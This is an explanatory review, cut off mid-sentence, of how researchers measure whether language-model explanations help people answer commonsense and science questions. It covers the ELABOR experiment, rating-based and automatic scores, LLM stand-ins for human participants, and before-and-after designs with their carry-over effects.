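# Testing whether model-generated explanations help people answer commonsense questions

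## What the test asks, and the experiment with 100 science questions

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, so it can write text of its own. It can be used to write explanations, which are short texts that accompany a question and are meant to help a person answer it. To measure whether an explanation helps, researchers can give people multiple-choice questions, show the explanation to only some of them, and compare how often each group picks the right option. The questions mostly require common sense or school science, so the people answering need no special training.

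The dataset that Khot, Clark and colleagues introduced in *QASC* (2019) includes the question "A polar bear does what to survive in its environment?" The listed, or gold, answer is "grows fur". A small language model that Wang, Srikumar and colleagues trained for *Elaboration-Generating Commonsense Question Answering at Scale* (2022) wrote a text to help answer it. The text begins "Polar bears have thick fur to keep them warm" and adds that the bears can swim and hunt, and that they live in cold areas. A hesitant reader would probably now choose the fur, but most adults would have chosen it anyway, and the remark about swimming might lead someone to a different option. Nobody can tell from the text alone how these effects add up over many readers and questions, so the test measures whether more people choose the gold answer with the text than without it.

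The gold answer is the option that the dataset marks as correct. People choose the gold answers, and they can make mistakes. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports how plausible people found each option in 250 questions from two well-known datasets. In one of them, CommonsenseQA, the gold answers had an average rating of 4.23, and the top-rated options averaged 4.33. The two averages would be equal if the gold answer always had the highest rating, so for at least some questions people preferred an option that the dataset marks as wrong.

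The people who answer are usually annotators, online workers who do small paid tasks through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The question-only group sees just the question and its options, while the explanation group also sees the explanation.

One kind of explanation, an elaboration, gives background knowledge about a question without defending a stated answer, as the sentences about polar bears do. Another kind, a rationale, is an argument for a particular option, such as "The answer is 'grows fur', because fur traps body heat." If the model has picked the wrong option, its rationale supports a wrong answer. An elaboration leaves the reader to choose the answer, though it can also mislead if it is false or one-sided.

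### The questions

QASC contains 9,980 science questions at the elementary and middle school level, each with eight answer options. Every question is based on two facts. Khot and colleagues gave a crowd worker one fact, such as "differential heating of air produces wind," and the worker searched 17 million sentences for a second fact to combine with it, such as "wind is used for producing electricity." The worker then joined the two and turned the result into a question, in this case "What can differential heating of air be harnessed for?" The correct answer is electricity production. The question doesn't mention wind, which links the two facts, but a short text of background knowledge could plausibly supply it.

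Workers originally wrote four options for each QASC question, but language models of the time did too well on those. Khot and colleagues therefore brought the total to eight by borrowing the correct answers to unrelated questions and keeping the ones that misled the models most. The options for a question about what makes the ground shake include "movement of tectonic plates", but also "clouds", "the sun" and "It's inherited from genes". A person can rule out several of these at a glance, so QASC is less daunting for people than the number of options suggests.

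Five other datasets recur in this research.

- CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), has five-option questions that crowd workers wrote from a database of everyday concepts, such as where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet (a bridge).
- For *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (2022), Talmor, Yoran and colleagues turned the writing into a game, in which players earned points for yes/no questions that a computer model got wrong, for example whether a playing card can cut soft cheese.
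- OpenBookQA, which Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues presented in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), has four-option questions that combine an elementary science fact with common knowledge.
- StrategyQA, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) by Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, consists of yes/no questions like the one in that title, where the reader has to work out the intermediate steps (when did Aristotle live, and when did laptops appear?).
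- Social IQA, by Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), describes an everyday situation and offers three options about somebody's motives, feelings or next move.

| Dataset | Options | Questions | Correct by pure guessing | Reported human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 8 | 9,980 | 12.5% | 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 12,247 | 20% | 88.9% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 2 (yes/no) | 14,343 | 50% | 94.1% |
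| OpenBookQA | 4 | 5,957 | 25% | about 92% |
| StrategyQA | 2 (yes/no) | 2,780 | 50% | 87% |
| Social IQA | 3 | 37,588 | 33.3% | 84–87% |

The teams measured human accuracy in different ways, so the figures should be compared with care. Sap and colleagues gave 1,800 finished questions to new workers. Mihaylov and colleagues reused the answers of the workers who had screened the questions for the dataset. Five workers answered each question, and it was kept only if at least four got it right, which raises the accuracy figure. The team also subtracted three points from its estimate to allow for sampling error. Still, people do well on all six datasets without help.

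### How ELABOR produces its texts

A system called ELABOR generated the polar bear text. In 2022 the usual source of good background text was GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which was expensive to run. Wang and colleagues wanted to get similar text from a model with less than 0.5% as many parameters.

ELABOR consists of two language models. The elaboration generator reads a question and writes background text. The answer predictor reads the question together with that text and gives a probability for each possible answer. In symbols, with *q* for the question, *e* for an elaboration and *a* for the correct answer, the quantity that training should raise is

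P(a | q) = Σₑ P(e | q) · P(a | e, q)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the generator writes a given elaboration, and the second is the probability that the predictor then reaches the correct answer. The sum runs over all possible elaborations, which are too many to compute, so Wang and colleagues approximated it. They had GPT-3 write 20 candidate elaborations per question, ran the answer predictor with each one, and trained the generator on the three that made the correct answer most probable. The slightly improved generator then wrote ten elaborations of its own, and they trained the predictor to reach the correct answer from those. They then repeated the cycle with a new batch of questions.

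The system has no gold answer to guide it on a new question. The generator writes ten elaborations, and the predictor scores every answer option with each one. The single highest score determines both the system's answer and the elaboration treated as the basis for it. When the predictor is confidently wrong, that elaboration may well support the wrong answer.

This training involves no human readers. An elaboration counts as good if it moves a small model towards the gold answer, and a text can do that without being much use to a person, or even true. In one example that Wang and colleagues print, the question asks what decreases tooth decay. ELABOR's text mentions fluoride in drinking water, then says it is added to the water "to prevent it from decaying". That explanation makes no sense, but "drinking water" is the listed answer. In another example, the question asks what an ear drum does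 when it hears something, and the text contains the answer, that it vibrates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge false and irrelevant elaborations as a limitation of the system.

The elaborations did help the answer predictor. The test used QASC's development questions, which researchers set aside for checking a model while they work on it. Without seeing the answer options, the predictor T5-large got 48.5% right alone and 54.2% with ELABOR's text. When it could see the options, the text raised its score from 57.6% to 64.0%. A predictor about four times as large gained less, from 74.7% to 76.8%.

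The models in ELABOR are far weaker than those of 2026. ELABOR's best reported score on OpenBookQA was 83.8%, with the larger predictor. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports 94.4% for GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model and which the experimenters did not train on that dataset. The human experiment with ELABOR is therefore of little use for judging what current models can write, but it is useful here as a small, simple example of the test.

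### 78 without the text, 81 with it

Wang and colleagues report the experiment in one paragraph of an appendix. They drew 100 questions at random from the 926 in QASC's development set. In one round, workers saw each question with its options and chose one answer. In another round, workers saw each question with the elaboration that ELABOR had generated for it, and again chose one answer. The two rounds used "non-overlapping annotators to ensure validity", so no one could remember the questions from the other round.

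The workers answered 78 of the 100 questions correctly without elaborations and 81 with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that their generator is "still beneficial to humans", even though commonsense questions seem much easier for people than for machines.

The comparison is sensible. It used the same questions in both rounds and measured correct answers rather than opinions of the text, which Wang and colleagues collected separately. Keeping the annotators apart also avoided an obvious problem. But a difference of three questions out of a hundred is small, and the paragraph leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it.

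The appendix doesn't give the number of people who took part or the number of answers per question. According to the main text, Wang and colleagues ran their other human evaluations on Mechanical Turk, with workers from English-speaking countries who had an approval rate of at least 99% over more than 1,000 tasks. The pay was an estimated 15 US dollars an hour. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. Presumably the experiment in the appendix used the same arrangement, in which case "correctly answered" means that at least two of the three workers chose the gold answer. Each round would then have taken 300 answers, which could have come from three people answering every question or from 300 people answering one each. The difference matters because, if only three people took part in a round, one careless worker could shift the total by several questions.

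A majority vote also needs a rule for ties. With eight options, three workers can easily pick three different ones. If one of those is the gold answer, the question could be counted as wrong, decided at random, or given to a fourth worker. Wang and colleagues don't state their rule. Only a few questions may have split this way, but the rounds differ by just three questions, so the rule could affect the comparison.

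It is also unclear how workers ended up in one round or the other. Assigning them at random would make it unlikely that the more able or more careful people gathered in one group, at least if the groups were large. "Non-overlapping" means only that no worker was in both groups. If Wang and colleagues posted the two rounds one after the other, for example, whoever was online at the time would have filled each round.

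It is also unclear which elaboration the explanation group read. ELABOR generates ten per question, and the appendix mentions "the generated elaboration" without explaining how it was chosen. Workers most likely saw the one behind the predictor's final answer, since Wang and colleagues used that rule in a related evaluation and for their printed examples. The paper doesn't report which questions people got right in each round. It also has no test of statistical significance, which would estimate how often a gap of three would occur by chance if the elaborations had no effect.

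The question-only group here scored 78%, well below the 93% human accuracy that Khot and colleagues report for QASC. The 93% is for the test questions and the 78% is for a sample of the development questions, but Khot and colleagues prepared both sets in the same way, and an unlucky draw of hard questions probably wouldn't account for the 15-point difference. Taking a majority vote of three should, if anything, have raised the score. Perhaps these workers hurried more. That would matter for the comparison between rounds too, because slightly more hurry in one round than in the other could produce a gap of three questions even if nobody learned anything from the text.

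## Why correct answers are counted, and not only ratings of helpfulness

Wang and colleagues also asked workers to rate ELABOR's texts, and the workers found an elaboration helpful for 70 of 100 QASC questions. This is compatible with a gain of only three correct answers, because people can find a text helpful even when it doesn't change their answer.

Researchers mainly judge explanations by asking people to rate them, scoring them with a program, or counting how many questions people answer correctly with their help. A rating measures a reader's opinion. A program's score measures some property of the text, such as its similarity to a human-written explanation or its effect on another model. Counting correct answers measures how well people answer when they have the explanation. This method costs the most, because researchers also need answers from people without the explanation for comparison.

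### What ratings are good for

Counting correct answers can't replace ratings for every purpose. ELABOR's nonsensical text about fluoride could still lead people to the listed answer, which would raise the count. Researchers have to ask readers whether a text is true, clear or pleasant to read.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) used ratings in this way in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. They had GPT-3 explain the gold answers to 250 CommonsenseQA questions, and three workers compared each explanation with one from an existing collection written by crowd workers. The workers preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in one such collection 79% of the time, but when the comparison came from a more careful collection, they preferred each about equally often.

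Workers also rated individual qualities of the explanations. GPT-3's explanations did well on grammar and factual accuracy but averaged only 0.1 for new information, where the best possible score was 1 and the more careful human explanations averaged 0.6. Workers' overall verdict on whether an explanation was acceptable had a correlation of only 0.05 with new information, compared with 0.31 with grammar, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone who doesn't know the answer presumably needs new information more than good grammar, so an overall rating can miss what most helps people answer correctly.

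### ELABOR's helpfulness ratings

Wang and colleagues first used ratings to check how well ELABOR's answer predictor selects GPT-3 texts for training. They took 100 training questions each from QASC and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Workers saw each question with its correct answer and, in random order, the top-scoring elaboration and a random discarded one. The workers rated each text as helpful (it "adds useful information to answer the question"), neutral (it makes no difference) or harmful (it misleads).

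The workers rated considerably more of the selected texts helpful, and fewer neutral or harmful. Comparing ratings this way is reasonable, since a generous worker would rate both texts generously. But the predictor selected texts that favour the gold answer, and the workers could see that answer too, so some agreement between its selections and their ratings was to be expected.

Workers rated ELABOR's own elaborations on development questions and found a helpful one for 70 questions. Wang and colleagues then tested their model on those 70. It answered 48 correctly with no elaboration, 51 with a different elaboration chosen at random, and 60 with the one that workers had called helpful. So the ratings did identify texts that were useful to a small language model.

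The only measurement for people is the rise from 78 to 81 correct answers. Comparing this directly with the 70 texts rated helpful is risky, because Wang and colleagues don't state that the two samples of 100 questions were the same, and the workers had different tasks. The question-only group missed 22 questions, so if the samples were the same, at least 48 of the 70 helpful texts would belong to questions that people got right anyway. A worker could honestly call those texts helpful because they contain useful information, even though the texts couldn't add any correct answers to the count.

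Seeing the answer makes it even easier to overrate a text, because the rater only has to judge whether the text fits the answer, without having to work the answer out from it. In a QASC question about what predicting the weather requires, the gold answer is meteorologists. According to ELABOR's text, forecasting "requires observing weather patterns and clouds". A rater who has just read "meteorologists" can easily make the connection, because meteorologists do the observing. Someone still looking for the answer gets no such hint, and might well prefer an option about clouds or instruments if there is one.

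Wang and colleagues showed workers the answer for the comparison of selected and discarded texts, but they don't say whether they did so for the 70. Wiegreffe and colleagues deliberately showed the answer because raters in their pilot studies had tended to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Showing the answer makes sense if the aim is to judge the writing, but the resulting ratings can't measure how well the text would help someone who doesn't know the answer.

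### Feeling helped and doing better

Hiding the answer from raters solves only part of the problem. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 300 maths and trivia questions that take several steps to answer. Language models had written two plans for each question, which explained how to find the answer without giving it. People first chose the plan they thought would help them more. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of the two to work with.

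The team measured how much each plan helped from whether people got the answer right on the first try, and how quickly. Since different people used the two plans, it also had to allow for differences in skill. For this it used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's skill and β is the difficulty of the question with that plan. The factor γ sets how sharply the chance changes with skill, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β helped more. Balepur and colleagues then checked how often various predictions had picked the more helpful plan, which random guessing would do half the time.

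| Who or what chose the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help people more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, by which plan helped it answer | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models (programs trained to score responses) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

People's preferences were thus barely better than chance. People also did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and with the other one, so the preferences didn't reflect what worked for each person. This is partly because some flaws show up only in use. One question asked where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand team, originated. Most people preferred a plan that used a single web search, but when someone tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer. A reader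 who judges an elaboration before trying to answer is in a similar position, although plans are not quite the same as explanations, and time counted here as well as accuracy.

Confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw yes/no questions from StrategyQA with GPT-4's answers and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

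The participants were predicting a model's answers, which may be wrong, so the study didn't test whether explanations help people find correct answers. Some of the added confidence may also have come from considering the same question a second time. Still, someone who measured only their confidence would have expected their predictions to improve much more than they did. Hong and Roth also found that a plausible detail in the explanation sometimes drew people away from a correct prediction. For example, one participant noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would consider police officers' work dangerous.

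If people like explanations just for being there, an empty one should please them as much as a good one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 people who had to choose the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, one group saw only the correct age and their error. A second group also read an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third read a real reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without explanations.

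People given real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The advantage over empty explanations is statistically clear. The advantage over no explanation is less certain, because it was significant when Shymanski and colleagues compared the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but not when they compared the errors themselves. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. People who did better in the test also tended to rate the practice section and the usefulness of the explanations higher, so those ratings partly reflected their own success.

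Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, found a milder mismatch. Twelve people answered quiz questions using a chatbot's answers, some of which contained deliberate errors. They scored 78.1% when suspect sentences were unmarked and 87.5% when colours showed the location and type of possible errors. When short written explanations were added to the colours, they scored 86.9%, yet they tended to rank versions with more information as more useful. The sample is too small to rule out a slight benefit from the written explanations.

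### Scores that need no readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like a program that predicts the results. It could use the accuracy of the model that wrote the explanation, or the similarity of the explanation to a good human-written one. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, compared both measures with the results of a human test on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. An explanation counted as useful if people answered wrongly before reading it and correctly afterwards, as not useful if they answered wrongly afterwards, and as unsure if they answered correctly both times.

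The model's accuracy and its rationale's similarity to the human one were both almost useless for predicting whether the rationale would help a person. For accuracy, Joshi and colleagues used Theil's U, which measures how much knowing one category reduces the uncertainty about another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The value was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA. For similarity, they used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts with the help of a language model. Its relation to human benefit, on a different measure that also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OpenBookQA.

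Joshi and colleagues proposed a replacement, GEN-U, which tests whether a rationale helps a model answer questions other than the one it was written for. They had noticed that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions. GPT-3 wrote these related questions, and crowd workers checked them. Some rephrase the original, some need similar reasoning, and others use the same facts but have the opposite answer. For example, "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" (yes) became "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?" (no).

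To score a rationale, one small language model answers each related question alone, and a second answers it with the original question's rationale. A rationale for the Kremlin question might state that the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland 85. If the model without it thinks the Kremlin is bigger and the model with it doesn't, the rationale earns a point. The full scoring is:

| Answer without the rationale | Answer with the rationale | Score |
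|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | −1 |

A rationale's GEN-U score is its most frequent score across the related questions, of which there were nearly six per original question. A score of −1 doesn't necessarily mean the rationale misled the model, since the model may have been wrong without it too. The three scores correspond to the human categories of useful, unsure and not useful.

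GEN-U's correlation with human benefit on StrategyQA was 0.227 in Theil's U, over six times the value for model accuracy. Joshi and colleagues still call this low, and the score misses most of what makes a rationale useful to a person. They also used GEN-U as a reward to train a model to write better rationales. In a new human test, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left people with a wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy dropped by two points. A weak score can still be somewhat useful in training, but it can't replace the human test used to measure these changes.

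### Language models in place of human readers

In more recent work, a large language model often takes the reader's place, and sometimes it only rates the text, as a human judge would. For *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes explanations of how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing tests that each rule out about half of the remaining possible faults. Three language models judged the explanations. When the team applied the system to two older teaching tasks, the models rated its explanations above hand-made ones that had helped people learn in earlier experiments.

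The researchers then checked the highest-scoring circuit explanations for errors and tested some of them on people. Of 144 participants, 40 practised without explanations, 62 with the system's explanations and 42 with short explanations by experts. All of them got feedback on their practice answers. They then solved problems about circuits, water pipes and searching a sorted list, and the three groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

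A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of this size. But in a further analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' short explanations did help with circuits, while the system's were no better than no explanation. Ai and colleagues suspect that the system's texts were too long and complicated for the task. The judges' instructions didn't tell them to penalise length or complexity, and asked them to consider depth and level of detail.

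A model can also do the reader's task. *ConSim* (2025) describes experiments in which language models take the place of people in studies of explanations. It justifies this by noting that such experiments can be much larger, and that earlier work found their conclusions tend to agree with those of human studies. It still presents them as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worth the money. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without, then compares how well they predict a third model's outputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also used a language model to make the predictions when they compared different kinds of explanation.

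When researchers have compared such stand-ins with real people, the match has often been poor. In Hong and Roth's study with 28 participants, a model given the same yes/no task agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), researchers ran an experiment with GPT-4o imitating the participants, then repeated it with real people and got widely different results. One difference was that real people tended to settle for an answer that was good enough.

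The text that helps a model may also differ from the text that helps a person. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on several versions of another model's reasoning. The long, raw version produced the best results for three of the four models, but people who rated the versions found it the hardest to follow.

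Most of these stand-ins are much less capable than the models of late 2026. Newer ones may imitate people better, but greater ability alone won't guarantee it. When Hong and Roth compared two model judges on a larger set of questions, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Similarly, a model that can answer nearly every commonsense question would have to answer as if it lacked that knowledge before its answers could show whether a text would have helped.

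## Asking the same people twice, and what the first answer does to the second

Ideally, a test of an explanation would have the same person answer a question without it and then with it, with no memory of the first attempt. That is impossible, so the ELABOR experiment gave its two rounds to different people. Other researchers accept that people will remember the first attempt and use a before-and-after design, in which the same person answers a question, reads the explanation and answers again.

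Comparing a person's two answers shows whether they changed their mind, but the explanation may not be the only cause. Carry-over is any effect of a person's earlier answers or conditions on their later answers. It can make an explanation look either more helpful or less helpful than it is.

### What can happen between the two answers

Suppose an annotator wrongly answers no to the earlier question about whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. She then reads the rationale that gives the two areas and sees the question again.

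She remembers the question and knows what she was missing, so she will probably go straight to the two numbers, which someone reading the question and the text together for the first time might skim over. Her memory then makes the explanation look more helpful than it would be to a new reader. If she had answered with the explanation first, she would remember the two areas when the question came back without them, so her unaided answer would be too good and the measured benefit too small.

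Answering a second time also gives the participant more time to think. She might picture a map of central Moscow, realise that the Kremlin is smaller than she had assumed, and change her answer without needing the numbers in the explanation. Researchers would still credit the explanation for the change, so extra thinking usually makes its benefit look larger than it is.

Research on exams suggests that reconsidering an answer can improve it, even without new information. *Going With First Instinct Not Always Best Test Strategy, Research Finds* (Adams, 2013) reports that people taking the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, raised their scores on average when they changed answers. In a study of 3,291 changed answers described in Everyday Psych's *Going Against Your Gut*, 51% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. These people chose which answers to change, presumably the ones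 they doubted, so requiring a second answer to every question might help less.

Practice on different questions can have a similar effect. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who received explanations with real reasons reduced their average error by 14.5% between the practice cases and the test, compared with 11.3% for people who received no explanations. A researcher who had tested only the first group could easily have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

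The annotator might also stick to her first answer, either to seem consistent or because she distrusts second thoughts. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) reports that most people believe they should avoid changing answers on a multiple-choice test, although nearly all the research suggests otherwise. An annotator who says no again for either reason might well have said yes if she had seen the explanation from the start, so sticking to a first answer makes the explanation's benefit look too small.

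Political scientists have measured something like this with opinions. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on each of three samples of Americans, 13,163 people in all. They randomly assigned people to answer a given question once or twice. In one experiment, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget increased their support for it. In one sample, the increase was 11.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who gave their opinion only afterwards, but 6.8 points among people who had also given it beforehand.

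Asking people the same question twice produced a smaller measured effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although most of the differences were not statistically significant on their own. People may feel more need to be consistent in their opinions about foreign aid than in their estimates of the Kremlin's size, so the reduction could be smaller for factual questions.

Being asked again can also seem like a hint that the first answer was wrong, since teachers often repeat a question for that reason. On a yes/no question, an annotator who takes the hint may switch to the only other answer, which corrects a wrong answer but spoils a right one. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how many people switch in each direction, while the number who go from wrong to right can only increase.

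An annotator who sees an explanation between two identical questions might guess that the researcher hopes it will change her answer. If she is cooperative, she will lean towards whichever answer the explanation supports. This exaggerates both the benefit of a good explanation and the harm done by a bad one.

### The before-and-after experiment by Joshi and colleagues

Joshi and colleagues used this design for the human test mentioned earlier, which drew its questions from StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. They avoided CommonsenseQA because people already outperformed the models of the time on it, and they wanted questions where a rationale could teach people something.

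The rationales came from GPT-3 and two much smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, these models chose the right answer between 56.7% and 67.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so many of their rationales argued for a wrong answer. The models are now of historical interest only, and the results shouldn't be taken as a measure of what current models can do.

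Eighty Mechanical Turk workers took part, averaging about 37 seconds per task. Workers first answered each question without the rationale, then saw the rationale and answered again. Five workers did this for each question, and a majority vote determined both the first and the second answer. Joshi and colleagues then put each rationale into one of three categories.

| Category | First answer | Second answer | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
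|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.83% | 15.26% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.00% | 54.88% |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.16% | 29.85% |

"Unsure" means the researchers couldn't tell whether the rationale had contributed anything, because people already knew the answer. Joshi and colleagues conclude that only a small share of the rationales were useful and that many misled people.

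Some of the useful rationales contain what a reader would need. One question asks whether Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, has lived through at least a baker's dozen (thirteen) of presidents. The rationale gives his year of birth and lists fourteen presidents. Another question asks whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the 1920s. The rationale wrongly dates the movement to the late 1600s, but it still counts as useful because most of the workers ended up with the right answer, which was yes.

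The idea for the GEN-U score came from a further test in which workers answered a related question, read the rationale for the original question, and then answered the related question again. The most informative related questions are those whose answer is the opposite of the original's, because someone who has merely picked up the original answer from the rationale will get them wrong. People answered 68.2% of these opposite-answer questions correctly when the rationale had been useful for the original question, and 39.3% when it had not.

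This suggests that many of the useful rationales taught people something, and that some of the others did harm, since people often did worse on related questions after reading them. However, the paper is unclear about whether people had already seen the rationale when they first answered a related question. The main text describes that answer as given without the rationale, but according to the appendix, workers went through the original question and its rationale beforehand, which would mean the first answer wasn't really unaided.

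### How much of "useful" comes from the rationale

Workers who ignored the rationale and guessed both times would still make some rationales look useful by this measure. On a yes/no question, their chance of being wrong the first time and right the second is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. On a question with four options, it is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%. Both figures are higher than the shares of useful rationales that Joshi and colleagues found.

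The workers were obviously not all guessing, since their first and second answers were right too often for that, but many were uncertain. Before they saw the rationale, their agreement on StrategyQA was only 0.18, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Joshi and colleagues explain that many of the questions depend on facts a person may not know. People who don't know the facts may easily give a different answer the second time, and on a yes/no question, anyone who switches from a wrong answer will be right.

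The experiment therefore needed a comparison group that answered twice without reading a rationale. If *F* is the share of correct first answers and *S* the share of correct second answers, the benefit could be estimated as

benefit = (S − F, with a rationale) − (S − F, without one)

For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with the rationale and from 60% to 64% without it, the rationale's estimated benefit is six points, and the other four points come from being asked again.

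If people answer both before and after reading an explanation, the control group needs to answer twice too. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people in the explanation groups judged whether a claim was true, read an explanation and judged the claim again. People in the control group judged it only once, so we can't tell from their answers how much a second attempt alone would have helped.

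A control group that answers twice without seeing an explanation accounts for some of the first answer's effect on the second. It covers extra thinking and any hint that people may see in being asked again. But because its members have no text to follow, it can't show how many people changed their answer to please the researcher. Giving them an empty explanation, as Shymanski and colleagues did with one of their groups, would come closer to showing this. If people stick to their first answers, they will do so in both groups, which limits how much difference even an excellent rationale can make.

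Workers in this experiment may have had a strong wish to please. The instructions that Joshi and colleagues gave them include a worked example about whether surgery can prevent an existential crisis. The imaginary worker answers no, reads that surgery can help people find meaning in their lives, and changes the answer to yes. The instructions also contain notices meant to make sure that workers use the explanations, and workers first had to pass a test that checked, among other things, whether they connected the explanation with the question properly. These measures are a sensible way to exclude people who don't read, but they also signal to the rest that a good worker follows the text, even when its reasoning is as weak as in the surgery example.

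### What the three percentages leave out

The "not useful" category has a different problem. It combines people who stayed wrong with people who were right until they read the rationale, though the rationale reduced accuracy only in the second group. One question asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The gold answer was no, but the rationale described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with him. This may have misled people who knew about the feud between the two men, or it may only have confirmed what others already thought, and both outcomes count as "not useful".

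As a result, nobody can work out from the three percentages whether the rationales raised or lowered accuracy. Adding the useful and unsure shares gives the accuracy after reading, which was 65.0% on StrategyQA and 45.1% on OpenBookQA. The accuracy before reading could have been almost anything:

- On StrategyQA, if people had been wrong from the start on all the "not useful" questions, accuracy rose by 17.8 points. If they had been right at first on all of them, it fell by 17.2 points.
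- On OpenBookQA, the same two assumptions give a rise of 15.3 points and a fall of 39.6 points.

The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes. The low accuracy on OpenBookQA looks like a sign of harm, since its creators estimated that people get about 92% right unaided, but that estimate came from different workers and a different procedure. Reporting four categories instead of three would have settled this, because the net change is the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong.

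The majority vote also hides some changes. If two of the five workers are right before reading the rationale and three are right afterwards, it counts as useful, although only one more answer is correct. If none are right before and two are right afterwards, it counts as not useful.

Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because workers answered twice no matter which model wrote the rationale. After reading GPT-3's rationales, the majority was right on 74.2% of the StrategyQA questions, compared with 55.9% after reading T5-Large's. Extra thinking time can't easily explain this 18-point gap, because workers had it in both cases.

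The comparison allows a rough estimate of how T5-Large's rationales affected accuracy. In the GPT-3 part of the experiment, the first answer was right on at least 53.9% of questions, those in the "unsure" category. If first answers were about as good in the T5-Large part, which used the same questions, its rationales raised accuracy by at most two points and may well have lowered it. T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models on these questions.

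### Showing each question with and without an explanation

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used repetition differently. It tested whether language models can work out how much one member of an online network trusts another. The model, or a person, sees a diagram of who trusts whom and how strongly, and has to infer a missing trust level. The outcome is still the number of correct answers, although these aren't commonsense questions like those in QASC.

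The team recruited 20 volunteers who had basic mathematical knowledge and were new to the subject. The questionnaire asked 12 questions twice, once alone and once with a language model's reasoning, for a total of 24 items. Each question appeared with reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one version of the questionnaire, DeepSeek-V3 in another and Llama 4 Maverick in a third, and each participant received one version at random. The team removed the model's final answer from the reasoning so that participants would have to read it carefully instead of copying the conclusion.

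Participants' accuracy was 28.97% higher with the explanations, and their confidence, on a four-point scale, was 24.73% higher. The accuracy gain is large, and more impressive because the final answer was hidden. But the paper doesn't state whether participants saw a question first with the explanation or without it, and the effect of the first answer on the second depends heavily on that order.

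If the unaided version always came first, participants had already worked on the problem when they saw the explanation, so the measured gain is probably too large. The gain is probably too small if the explained version came first, because participants could remember the reasoning when the same diagram returned without it. The explanations could also help with other questions. For example, a participant who learns from one of them that a chain of trust is only as strong as its weakest link can use that rule for the rest of the questionnaire.

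Mixing the two orders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what happens when chance assigns people to one order or the other and the researcher averages the results. In the terms used here, their result is

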